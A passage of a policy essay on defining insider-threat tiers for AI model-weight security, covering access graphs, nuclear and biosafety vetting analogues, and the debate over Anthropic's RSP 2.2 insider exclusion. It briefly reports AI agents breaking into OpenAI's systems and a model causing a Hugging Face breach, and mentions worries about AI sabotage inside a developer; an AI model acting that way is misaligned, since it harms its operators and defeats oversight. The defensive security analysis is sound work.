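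These considerations favour defining tiers by access and using motive to decide who may enter them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to vetting. Its agenda, which drew on interviews with industry leaders, government officials and other experts, includes staff vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", though this wasn't among the ten priorities the experts rated most important. Vetting 30 people thoroughly is also more practical than vetting 2,000, so a company would probably need access tiers even if it thought motive mattered most.

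### What an employer can observe and change

Even where skill still matters, an employer would struggle to base tiers on it, because hiring records soon go out of date and don't show what a person can do with an AI agent. In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, the user mainly needed to be able to install Claude Code, an ability few employers would record as a security skill.

Testing everyone's skill regularly wouldn't solve this, because an employee who planned a theft could deliberately do badly, especially if a high score brought closer monitoring. Honest employees would also have a reason to hide their abilities.

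A company can list permissions and have a second person check the list. If the list has gaps, the company can at least investigate and correct them. It can also change permissions. If an engineer moves to a team that doesn't use the weights, the company can remove their access the same day, but it can't remove their knowledge of computer security.

### The public record on weight theft

Actual thefts would be the best test of whether skill or access matters more, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since.

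Several incidents in 2026 came close in some respects. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Such extraction usually means training another model on the original's answers, which requires neither an insider nor a copy of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that AI agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

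The recent allegations against employees involve fairly simple methods. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). A former OpenAI engineer is charged with hiding a recorder at the company to capture confidential conversations about its AI technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). His trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). If the allegations are true, both people relied mainly on access to the files or the building.

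Two allegations are too few to show that access matters more than skill, and cases like these are also a biased sample. Companies and prosecutors can only accuse people they know about, and a skilled insider is harder to catch. A developer that discovers a theft may also have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. The lack of confirmed cases therefore doesn't show whether weight theft is rare or whether thieves are good at hiding it.

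## What should count as access?

A person's granted access is what their current permissions allow, and their reachable access is everything they could obtain from there by requesting a permission, granting it to themselves, changing code, handling hardware or exploiting a flaw. If a developer put everyone with permission to open the model weights in a high tier and everyone else in a low one, the tiers would reflect only granted access.

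*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) explains this gap with four layers of policy. The ideal policy covers people and purposes. For example, Yasmin may read medical records to treat patients, but not to sell the information to an insurer. A computer can't enforce that rule, because it registers only accounts and actions, not who is typing or why. The feasible policy therefore contains only rules that a computer can apply. The configured policy is the settings in place, including any permissions that administrators forgot to remove when someone left. The last layer is everything that is possible on the real system, including actions that its flaws allow.

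Granted access is what the configured policy allows, and reachable access is what a person can get to. Bishop and colleagues argued that being an insider is a matter of degree. If a company worries about printed documents leaving the building, a janitor is more of an insider than an employee who works from home.

### Seven kinds of access

The permission to open the weights is one kind of access. At least six others can lead to the same files.

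A server has to load the weights into memory before it can answer a user's question. Someone with administrator rights on that server may be able to read them there without opening the storage system. Readers of Anthropic's security policy have disagreed about whether such a person has access to the weights, and the answer depends partly on how "access" is defined.

Some employees don't have permission to access the weights but can request it. How much access this gives them depends on how strictly managers review requests. If managers approve 95 of every 100 requests within an hour, an employee who can ask can usually get to the weights that quickly. The right to ask gives much less access if managers refuse most requests and check the reasons for the rest.

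An insider who can grant access has more power than one who can only request it. Managers who approve requests can grant access, and so can whoever runs the system that stores the approvals. That person may be able to give access to a colleague, a new account or themselves.

The software that runs a model needs permission to read its weights, so someone who can change that software may be able to use that permission without having their own. This applies to the people who write the software and those who maintain the system that builds and installs it.

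Physical access can bypass permissions. Before a June 2006 election in San Diego County, some poll-worker supervisors took electronic voting machines home, in some cases for more than a week. Bishop and colleagues counted the people living with these supervisors as insiders because they could handle the machines. Data-centre staff can likewise handle the servers that run a model, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

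Software can also act in a person's name. As Dunagan, Zheng and Simon explained in *Heat-ray* (2009), a computer typically keeps a digital ticket that lets it make requests for the logged-in user. Anyone who controls the computer can also use the ticket. An AI agent running under an engineer's account raises a similar problem, because a colleague who can instruct the agent may be able to use the engineer's permissions.

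### Drawing access as a graph

These kinds of access matter most in combination. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026), a thesis on defending company networks, quotes John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs."

A graph in this sense is a set of points joined by arrows. For an AI developer, the points would be people, accounts, groups of accounts, machines, programs and copies of the weights. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use or control the second. A path is a chain of arrows. Suppose a maintainer can change the build system, the build system installs software on a server, and the server can read the weights. The maintainer then has a path to the weights, even though no single permission connects the two.

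Dunagan and colleagues drew such a graph for a large organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using March 2007 data. The arrows represented logins, group memberships and administrator rights. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could take over more than 1,000 others. Few of the decisions that made this possible would have looked reckless at the time. For example, an administrator had changed jobs and kept the old privileges, or someone had given a large group access to a machine for a presentation and forgotten to remove it.

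The team then used software to find the arrows whose removal would break the most paths. In under three hours, it went through 9,000 proposals and marked 1,745 changes that wouldn't stop people from doing their jobs. With those changes made in the graph, only 41 of 1,000 machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others.

Simpler rules did much worse. Removing administrator rights from groups that had many members and rights on many machines left more than 500 such starting points. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 770, and doing both left more than 240. These rules rank each group or account by its own connections and ignore where the paths lead. A permission list has the same weakness. The data come from a single organisation almost 20 years ago, and the starting points were machines rather than people, but the comparison is still a good reason to look at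 whole paths.

A developer could build its own graph backwards from the weights. It would first mark every copy and every machine that processes one, then add the accounts, programs and people with an arrow to any of those points, and repeat that second step until it found nobody new. Bishop and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, starting with known users and adding people with indirect access through them. Their procedure includes contractors, cleaners and visitors from the start.

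The graph also has to show where information can go. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop distinguishes the transfer of a right to information from the transfer of the information itself. If an engineer saves a copy of the weights in a shared folder, everyone who can open the folder can read them, even though nobody's permissions have changed. The graph should then include the folder as another copy of the weights.

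### An illustrative set of tiers

A developer can use a graph to assign each person to a tier based on the most that any path would let them do. The five tiers below are illustrative, and a real developer might draw the lines elsewhere.

| Tier | Most that any path allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No path to the weights, beyond what any customer has | Using payroll software and the public chatbot |
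| 2 | Use through a restricted internal interface | Testing an unreleased model by sending it questions |
| 3 | Running one's own code against the weights | Measuring what happens inside the model during a task |
| 4 | Reading or copying the weights | Moving a model's files to another server |
| 5 | Controlling who may do any of these | Adding accounts to the group that can copy the files |

The exception for customers in tier 1 is necessary because every user of a chatbot makes some use of its weights, so the lowest tier would be almost empty without the exception.

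Outside evaluators, who test models for developers, already use similar access tiers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes black-box access, in which an evaluator sees only a model's answers; grey-box access to some of its internal workings; and white-box access to its weights, architecture and training data. A scheme for employees needs another tier above white-box access, because some employees can change everyone else's permissions.

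The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 is the hardest to maintain because code that can use the weights may also be able to send them elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code to run on the isolated systems that hold the weights, and would ban interactive coding there. They also warn that current AI chips can't stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to get data out. A researcher who can run any code and send out any amount of output therefore belongs in tier 4, whatever the permission is called.

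Two people in the same tier can still differ in how long their access lasts, how much of the weights they can take and whether they can act alone.

Standing access gives an engineer 8,760 hours a year in which to copy the weights, compared with 24 hours for a two-hour permission granted once a month. Hurel and colleagues list access persistence as a separate risk and recommend time-bound access for evaluators.

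The amount of data a person can remove matters because the files are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a person who can remove one gigabyte a day would need about five and a half years to take them all. At 100 gigabytes a day, it would take 20 days.

Whether someone can act alone depends on how many people a path requires. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, calculated the number of participants necessary and sufficient to share information in a simplified model of a computer system. A developer could label each path in its graph with the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate. The developer should count people rather than accounts. If copying the weights takes approval from two accounts, and one administrator can reset both passwords, the path needs only one person.

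### Six roles at one developer

Bishop and colleagues tried their approach on an imaginary company that writes software for recording property sales. The scores, from 0 to 100, measured how much damage each person could do by tampering with the systems they could reach. A system administrator who could reach the servers and the backups scored 75, and the company's president, who could reach only the backups, scored 70. A developer working from home scored 60, and so did his wife, who could use the same computer. A janitor who swept the server room scored 50. Bishop and colleagues called the scoring unrealistically simple, but it shows how much a ranking by access can differ from the organisation chart.

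A similar exercise for an AI developer might involve six people. A research scientist runs experiments on the model in an isolated system with a tight output limit. An inference engineer keeps the model answering users' requests and has permission to read the weights. A build-system maintainer looks after the system that builds and installs the servers' software. An identity administrator creates accounts and assigns them to groups. A recruiter uses only personnel software. A data-centre technician repairs servers, often without an escort.

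Suppose the maintainer knows the most about computer security and the recruiter the least. The identity administrator came from the help desk and does most of the job through menus, so they rank fourth in security knowledge. The table describes a case where the output limit works and nobody has found a route from the personnel software to the weights.

| Role | Rank by security skill | Tier and rank by granted access | Tier and rank by reachable access |
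|---|---|---|---|
| Build-system maintainer | 1st | Tier 1, joint 3rd | Tier 4, joint 2nd |
| Inference engineer | 2nd | Tier 4, 1st | Tier 4, joint 2nd |
| Research scientist | 3rd | Tier 3, 2nd | Tier 3, 5th |
| Identity administrator | 4th | Tier 1, joint 3rd | Tier 5, 1st |
| Data-centre technician | 5th | Tier 1, joint 3rd | Tier 4, joint 2nd |
| Recruiter | 6th | Tier 1, joint 3rd | Tier 1, 6th |

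The identity administrator's tier changes the most when access includes the permissions a person can grant. Identity administrators have no permission on the weights, so a list of people who can open the files puts them in the same tier as the recruiter. But they can add accounts, including their own, to the group that can read the weights. They don't need to find a flaw or write any code, because granting access is their job. How far a company can restrict such administrators is a separate question, but they belong in the top tier until it does.

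The maintainer moves up because the servers run whatever the build system installs. If the same system also builds the program that checks permissions, the maintainer belongs in tier 5. The technician moves up because the servers decrypt the weights in memory to use them, and the technician can handle those servers while they are running. This path is less certain than the other two because getting data out of a working machine may take special equipment, and a single server may hold only part of the model.

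The research scientist has the same access in both columns but falls from second to fifth in rank because three people with no permission on the weights turn out to have more. If the company concentrated its controls on people who visibly work with the model, it would watch the scientist more closely than any of those three.

Duration, quantity and the ability to act alone help rank the three people in tier 4. The inference engineer can read the complete weights at any time without anyone's help. If a second person has to approve every change to the build system, the maintainer needs either an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The technician can act only during a shift and perhaps on only a few servers. An escort would make acting harder, and the SL5 draft requires one for anyone who lacks its highest clearance, including vendors. The engineer would therefore rank first in the tier, although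 the company could change that order by changing its procedures.

### Auditability and accuracy

Granted access is easy to audit because two auditors with the same permission list should count the same people, and a regulator or customer can ask to see it. But in the six-role example, the list would leave out three of the four people who could copy the weights or authorise someone else to do so.

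Reachable access would include all four, but it is much harder to establish. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether a user could obtain a particular right. The question can be answered in more restricted models. In the take-grant model, which has fixed rules for passing rights between points in a graph, Bishop notes that checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

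More seriously, the graph may be wrong. Bishop calls an abstract model safe if nobody in it can obtain a right they shouldn't have, and a real system secure only if it also implements the model correctly. An undiscovered flaw is an arrow missing from the graph, and calculations on the graph won't reveal it. Known arrows also go out of date. Dunagan and colleagues checked administrator rights only periodically, so their data could miss recent changes.

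A definition that counts every path as access can also put most employees in the upper tiers. Ngo cites a 2025 finding that about 70 per cent of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most sensitive accounts and resources. Those networks used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and an AI developer's network may be quite different. But if the same share applied to a developer with 2,000 employees, that would be 1,400 people, too many to supervise closely.

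A result like that is still useful because it shows that the company's network is badly divided. The company can then remove paths, as Dunagan and colleagues did, before it assigns people to tiers, but it won't be able to remove them all. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) assumes that a defender can block only a limited number of arrows, partly because an organisation needs some of them for its normal work.

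A developer could also grade paths by how likely they are to work. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), an attacker who tries an arrow may succeed, fail or trigger detection. After a failure, the attacker can try another route, but detection ends the attack. Suppose an insider has two independent one-step routes to the weights, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. If each attempt also has a 10 per cent chance of detection, the insider has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the weights. Raising the chance of detection to 40 per cent lowers the chance of success to 55 per cent. Monitoring can therefore reduce someone's reachable access even if it leaves every route open. But the developer would have to guess most of these probabilities, and two auditors might guess very differently.

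A workable compromise would be to count every path that someone can document. This would include rights to request or grant access, the ability to change relevant code, physical access, software that acts for someone else, and known flaws that the company hasn't fixed. It would leave out flaws that nobody has found, because they give no basis for placing one employee in a higher tier than another. The company would have to prepare for those in other ways, such as monitoring the weights themselves and hiring people to attack its systems. It would also have to redraw the graph whenever its systems changed or a test revealed a new path.

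An auditor could check such a graph by asking for the evidence behind each arrow and testing a sample of the places where the developer says no arrow exists. The developer could then report two figures, such as 30 people with permission to read the weights and 85 with a documented path to reading them or controlling who can. The second figure would better reflect how many people have access, but it would depend on how thoroughly the developer had searched, and one that never looked for indirect paths could report 30 for both.

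## How do nuclear, biological and government security sort insiders?

Nuclear sites, laboratories that hold dangerous microbes and government agencies sort their staff mainly by what their jobs let them access. Several schemes count indirect access as well as formal permissions. None of the schemes below places someone in a higher category for greater technical skill.

### Nuclear sites

The IAEA recommends matching checks on staff to their access and authority, but leaves the details to each country. People who administer networks, arrange remote access to sensitive information or work with nuclear material should face more frequent and thorough trustworthiness checks than people in human resources. This groups network administrators with people who handle nuclear material, even if they never go near it themselves.

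The IAEA also describes insiders by their behaviour. A passive insider only passes on information. An active, non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit, for example by ignoring an alarm, and would probably stop if likely to be identified. An active, violent insider is willing to use force. These descriptions help a site write attack scenarios and test its defences against them. They would be little use for sorting employees, because nobody knows in advance which kind of insider a person might become.

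The IAEA discusses technical skill mainly in its advice on barriers. Layers of different barriers can force an insider to use various tools and skills, which takes time and gives others more chances to notice. The insider may have to smuggle in the tools or learn the skills elsewhere. An AI model that supplies the skills would remove part of that delay. The IAEA already expected delay to work poorly on computer systems, where an insider may have credentials that let them straight in. For those systems, it recommends relying on prevention and, even more, on detection and response.

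The US Department of Energy has a stricter scheme for the jobs closest to nuclear weapons. Its rules appear in eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), part of the US government's online code of regulations. Four kinds of job require certification:

- jobs with access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material, or responsibility for moving or protecting it
- jobs that involve working with, protecting or transporting nuclear explosives or selected components
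- jobs with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect such shipments
- any other job that could significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, if senior officials approve adding it

The third kind requires no contact with the material. A planner who knows a convoy's weak points, for example, needs certification because of that knowledge alone.

The programme's definition of access is also broad, and includes being close enough to the material to steal or damage it "in spite of any controls that have been established". A technician who works beside a locked container could therefore have access even without permission to open it. This definition is close to that of reachable access, given earlier.

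Before managers nominate a job under the fourth heading, they must check whether tighter controls on access would make certification unnecessary. If so, they must introduce those controls where practicable.

To be certified, a candidate must hold a Q clearance, the department's highest, and pass an annual review by a supervisor, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. The medical assessment includes an interview with a psychologist. Random drug and alcohol tests occur at least once every 12 months, and some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie detector test. Anyone returning from five or more consecutive days of sick leave must first see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists. Officials must resolve any doubt about a person's eligibility against that person.

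Supervisors who reasonably believe someone is unreliable must immediately take them off the work and bar them from the material, even under escort. Removal alone isn't a reason to cut the person's pay, which may make supervisors more willing to act on a suspicion they can't yet prove.

Assessors receive a description of the knowledge, skills and abilities each job requires. They use it to judge whether a person is medically fit for the work, not how capable the person would be of theft.

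### Biological laboratories

US regulations control a list of microbes and toxins called select agents. The most tightly controlled group, Tier 1, includes the bacterium that causes anthrax. The government introduced Tier 1 along with physical security standards, assessments of staff before they get access, and monitoring afterwards (Justia, 2012).

Anyone with access to any select agent needs federal approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The regulations on eCFR limit approval to three years. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also assess each person itself.

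Under the regulations, a person has access if they possess an agent or have "the ability to gain possession" of it. The US health department, HHS, applies this to laboratories that only store agents, so people who can get into the freezers need approval. An approved person must continuously escort any unapproved cleaners and repair staff who work where they might reach an agent.

Skill plays almost the opposite role from the one it plays in RAND's attacker categories. Everyone with access must have suitable education, training or experience, because an untrained person could cause an accident. Laboratories therefore tend to give access to their most skilled people. This makes it hard to tell whether skill or access enabled cases of misuse by scientists, since the people involved usually had both.

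The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests what a laboratory might review before granting access to Tier 1 agents, including work history, criminal records and references. The laboratory might ask referees about anything that could make the person vulnerable to coercion. Supervisors may need extra checks, such as a review of complaints against them and how well they retain staff. After granting access, the laboratory must have staff report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The Federal Select Agent Program also suggests annual performance evaluations and periodic reviews of criminal records.

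The guidance then sorts people into those who don't currently need access, those who need it only in working hours, and those who need it at any time. The Federal Select Agent Program explains that fewer people with access, for fewer hours, means fewer opportunities for an incident. It also advises laboratory leaders to give people a way to opt out of Tier 1 work. Someone going through a personal crisis could then step back without anyone having to accuse them of anything.

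The strictest rules are for the smallpox virus. Anyone with independent, unescorted access needs a Top Secret clearance, and the virus must sit behind at least four security barriers, compared with three for other Tier 1 agents.

### Government clearances

Part 1400 of title 5 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sorts national security jobs by how much damage the person in the job could do. Noncritical-sensitive jobs could allow significant or serious damage, and include those that need access to Secret information. Critical-sensitive jobs could allow exceptionally grave damage, and include those that need access to Top Secret information. Special-sensitive jobs, the highest level, could allow "inestimable" damage. An agency classifies the job first, and the level determines how thoroughly investigators look into the person who will fill it.

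The United Kingdom also bases vetting on access, including how often people see classified material and whether they are supervised. Its Security Check is for people who need frequent, uncontrolled access to secret information. Developed Vetting, which includes a long personal interview, is for people who need the same kind of access to top secret information. But a Security Check can be enough for someone who sees top secret material only occasionally and under supervision.

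In both countries, a clearance makes someone eligible to see information at that level, but they still need a work-related reason to see any particular document.

| Scheme | Trigger | Main checks | Renewal | Rule against acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guidance | Access and authority | Identity, work history, trustworthiness | Periodic, and more frequent for greater access | Constant surveillance of occupied inner areas, for example by the two-person rule |
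| US Human Reliability Program | Access to nuclear material, explosives or information about weaknesses in their protection | Q clearance, medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests | Every year | None in the certification rules |
| US Tier 1 select agents | Possession, or ability to gain possession | Federal risk assessment, laboratory's own suitability assessment | Federal approval at least every three years, with monitoring in between | No general rule |
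| US position designations | Damage the job could allow | Background investigation matched to the level | Mostly continuous checks of records | Not part of the clearance |
| UK vetting | Classification of information, frequency of access and supervision | Record checks, with a detailed interview at the highest level | Periodic reviews | Not part of the clearance, but supervision can lower the level required |

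### Why biology largely rejected the two-person rule

The two-person rule is harder to apply than it sounds. The IAEA says both people need a clear view of each other and of the material, and enough training to recognise an unauthorised act. It also recommends changing the pairs whenever possible, because long friendships can make people complacent.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on misuse of biological research, found a general lack of support for the two-person rule when it consulted experts in 2009. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, the board didn't recommend the rule for broad use and said institutions should consider it only after assessing its risks and effects. Safety is one likely reason, since the rule puts a second person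 at risk of infection.

That objection doesn't apply to an AI developer, where a second engineer in another building can approve a request. The IAEA's point about training is still relevant, because a reviewer who can't tell that a code change would send weights to an outside server adds little protection. Skill therefore matters in choosing reviewers, even if it doesn't determine which insiders they monitor.

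### Evidence that these programmes work

There is little direct evidence that vetting and monitoring prevent insider attacks. The IAEA says preventive measures can be effective but are difficult to evaluate quantitatively. It recommends testing whether procedures are adequate and whether employees follow them. Sites can more easily measure how likely they are to detect a theft and how quickly they respond.

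Inspectors of US laboratories have a similar problem. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that, at a minimum, they look for a formal description of the suitability programme and check that everyone involved has enrolled and had adequate training. A laboratory could pass these checks and still fail to notice a scientist who planned to steal an agent.

The best-known failures involve people who had already passed screening. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that this was true of people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases. These cases are a good reason to keep monitoring people after they get access, but they don't show that screening is useless, because usually only people who pass get access, and nobody can count the thefts that screening prevented.

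Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 employees would steal model weights if they could, and that screening flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. In a company of 2,000, it would flag about 100 innocent people and probably at least one of the two potential thieves. Among the 30 people who can read the complete weights, it would flag one or two innocent people, few enough for the company to investigate each case properly.

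*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (NSABB 2009), a presentation by the same advisory board, warned that an overly burdensome programme could deter responsible scientists from doing the research, including work on vaccines and treatments. Regulators sometimes loosen their rules for similar reasons. In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed less frequent random drug testing for most employees of the companies it licenses (NRC 2026).

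### How organisations came to follow the rules

Organisations also have to follow a scheme once it exists. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared seven US programmes that make organisations adopt security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies and industry bodies set up these programmes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

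Mitch and colleagues found that successful programmes need a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or the loss of benefits for those who don't comply. Programmes weak in any of these had less widespread compliance and more frequent security gaps. The researchers also stressed keeping requirements proportionate to each organisation's risk and capacity, and involving the organisations in designing them.

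These findings cover whether organisations adopt security measures, not whether the measures stop insiders. Still, they suggest that an AI developer's access tiers would be more reliable if someone outside the company checked them. Otherwise, a developer under pressure to release a model could move people into a lower tier or grant exceptions without anyone objecting.

Established rules may not be permanent. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would make many of its regulations expire unless it extended them. The rule would not take effect if objections led the department to withdraw it. Most of the affected regulations would expire after one year, but those for the Human Reliability Program would last five because the department considered the program important for protecting staff, facilities and materials.

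### What AI developers can and can't borrow

The same order of decisions suits AI developers, who can work out what each job gives access to, reduce that access where possible, and only then decide how closely to vet the person. They can also adopt the broad definitions of access in the nuclear and biological rules, which would cover a build-system maintainer or a data-centre technician even if neither has permission to open the model weights.

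Stock-taking, which nuclear facilities use to detect missing material, carries over badly to AI developers. Suppose a vault starts the month with 10 kilograms of nuclear material, 2 kilograms arrive and 3 leave, so staff should find 9. If they find 8.9, either the measurements are off or 100 grams are missing. Copying model weights removes nothing, so a count wouldn't reveal it. The developer has to detect the copying itself or catch the copy on its way out.

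Biology is a closer match here, because a thief could take a tiny sample of a living microbe and grow more elsewhere. Laboratories must audit agents in long-term storage when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. But an audit that counts vials could miss such a sample, which may be partly why the biological rules focus so much on who can get near the agents.

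AI developers also change faster than the organisations these schemes were written for. An engineer can join a new team and get new permissions the same day, while the nuclear programme recertifies people once a year. A developer could separate vetting from tier assignment, as government clearances do. It could vet people annually for the highest tier they might need, but update their actual tier whenever their permissions change. The select agent regulations already require laboratories to change people's access to related computer systems when their roles change.

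Government vetting powers are the hardest part for AI developers to copy. A private company can call referees and, with consent, check criminal and credit records. It can't search intelligence files, and US law bars most private employers from using lie detector tests and limits the medical questions they can ask. Mitch and colleagues suggested giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. But US security clearances generally go only to citizens, and AI developers employ many researchers from other countries. A developer that required a clearance for its highest tier might have to reassign some of the people who know its models best.

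## Which AI companies and rules already define insiders by access?

Nuclear and biological rules identify the people who could get hold of dangerous material and place them under closer control. In May 2025, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, similarly distinguished insiders by their access to its model weights, but it did so to specify which insiders its security standard did not have to stop.

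### How Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out which safeguards a model needed as it became more capable. If the company couldn't show through testing that a model was far enough below certain thresholds, it had to move the model from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 had a deployment standard to guard against misuse by users and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights.

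Two thresholds triggered the ASL-3 security standard. One was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

ASL-2 security only had to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic said it would be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal weights, including organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. This commitment did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.

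Anthropic qualified its promise about employees in a footnote. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it had said it would mitigate most insider risk and had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, it excluded far more people. It promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had no access, standing or temporary, to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people with "persistent access" to those systems or the ability to request temporary access, and every insider compromised by a state, however skilled.

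The definition of a "sophisticated" insider doesn't include technical skill, despite the term. An engineer who opened the weights every day was a sophisticated insider even if they knew nothing about hacking, while a security expert on a team with no access to those systems, and no right to request it, was a basic one.

The definition also counted someone as sophisticated if they could ask for two hours of access, even if they had never asked. That covers one part of reachable access, as defined earlier, but the footnote didn't mention people who could grant themselves access or change the software that runs on those systems.

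### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision". Eight days after it took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

The policy's changelog gave a separate reason for each threshold. For weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, which generally wouldn't require stealing the weights.

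The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable on likelihood, but theft is much harder to undo. The point about employee numbers is weaker, because a single thief who publishes the weights gives them to everyone. The point also depends on how many employees are "capable" of theft, and that number may have grown since May 2025 as AI agents have become better at hacking.

### How many employees did the exclusion cover?

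Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections. He objected mainly that outsiders didn't know what fraction of employees the change excluded. Anthropic hadn't explained what it meant by systems that process model weights. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a restricted and highly trusted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

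He also questioned whether the company could exclude these insiders and still keep its promise about outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's controls wouldn't stop an engineer from copying the weights, they probably wouldn't stop a criminal who had taken over the engineer's laptop and credentials either, unless something detected the takeover first. The promise to stop criminal groups would then depend heavily on protecting the accounts of everyone in the excluded group, so the group's size would matter even if every member were honest.

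He also said that security-minded staff can judge their company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Once the standard no longer has to stop them, he argued, being able to steal the weights easily no longer shows that the company has broken its promise.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic might not have met the original wording when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. He acknowledged possible innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. He also said other AI companies had worse security commitments.

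He also disputed the reasons in the changelog. He argued that a thief might take a model for its commercial value, and that the model could then spread to people who wanted it for weapons. A stolen model that could automate junior research might also speed up AI development at a less careful organisation. And ASL-3 had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models much more capable than the first one to need it.

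### Did the definition include cloud staff?

Six months later, the dispute was about people outside Anthropic. The company runs Claude in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, so those companies' machines process Claude's weights.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a team at one of the cloud companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Anthropic's model weights, and that a competent team could then extract them.

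Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against certain types of attacker, whether or not they were likely to attack, so he thought it should either keep the promise or change it.

Two people from Anthropic replied, including Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, who wrote that ASL-3 protections applied to all the company's cloud environments and that it had made no exceptions for any provider. Habryka reported that Clinton later told him the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed his concerns.

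The other reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who later led development of version 3 of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Karnofsky said the May update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He supported a broad reading of "insider" by citing the CISA definition described earlier, which includes vendors and other outsiders with authorised access. Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic thought the word covered a cloud provider's staff.

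They also disagreed about how many people would count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't give a figure, but said he expected most of the people covered to work at Anthropic and didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

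Habryka then pointed out that the policy referred to access to systems that process the weights, not authorised access to the weights themselves. A data-centre manager could have access to those systems without being authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He later commented that he considered cloud staff with physical access but no authorised access to be in scope, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. Habryka doubted that it was. A later section covers whether cloud hardware can keep out the people who operate it.

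As Karnofsky understood it, the exchange narrowed the exclusion considerably, but readers couldn't have inferred this from the policy's text.

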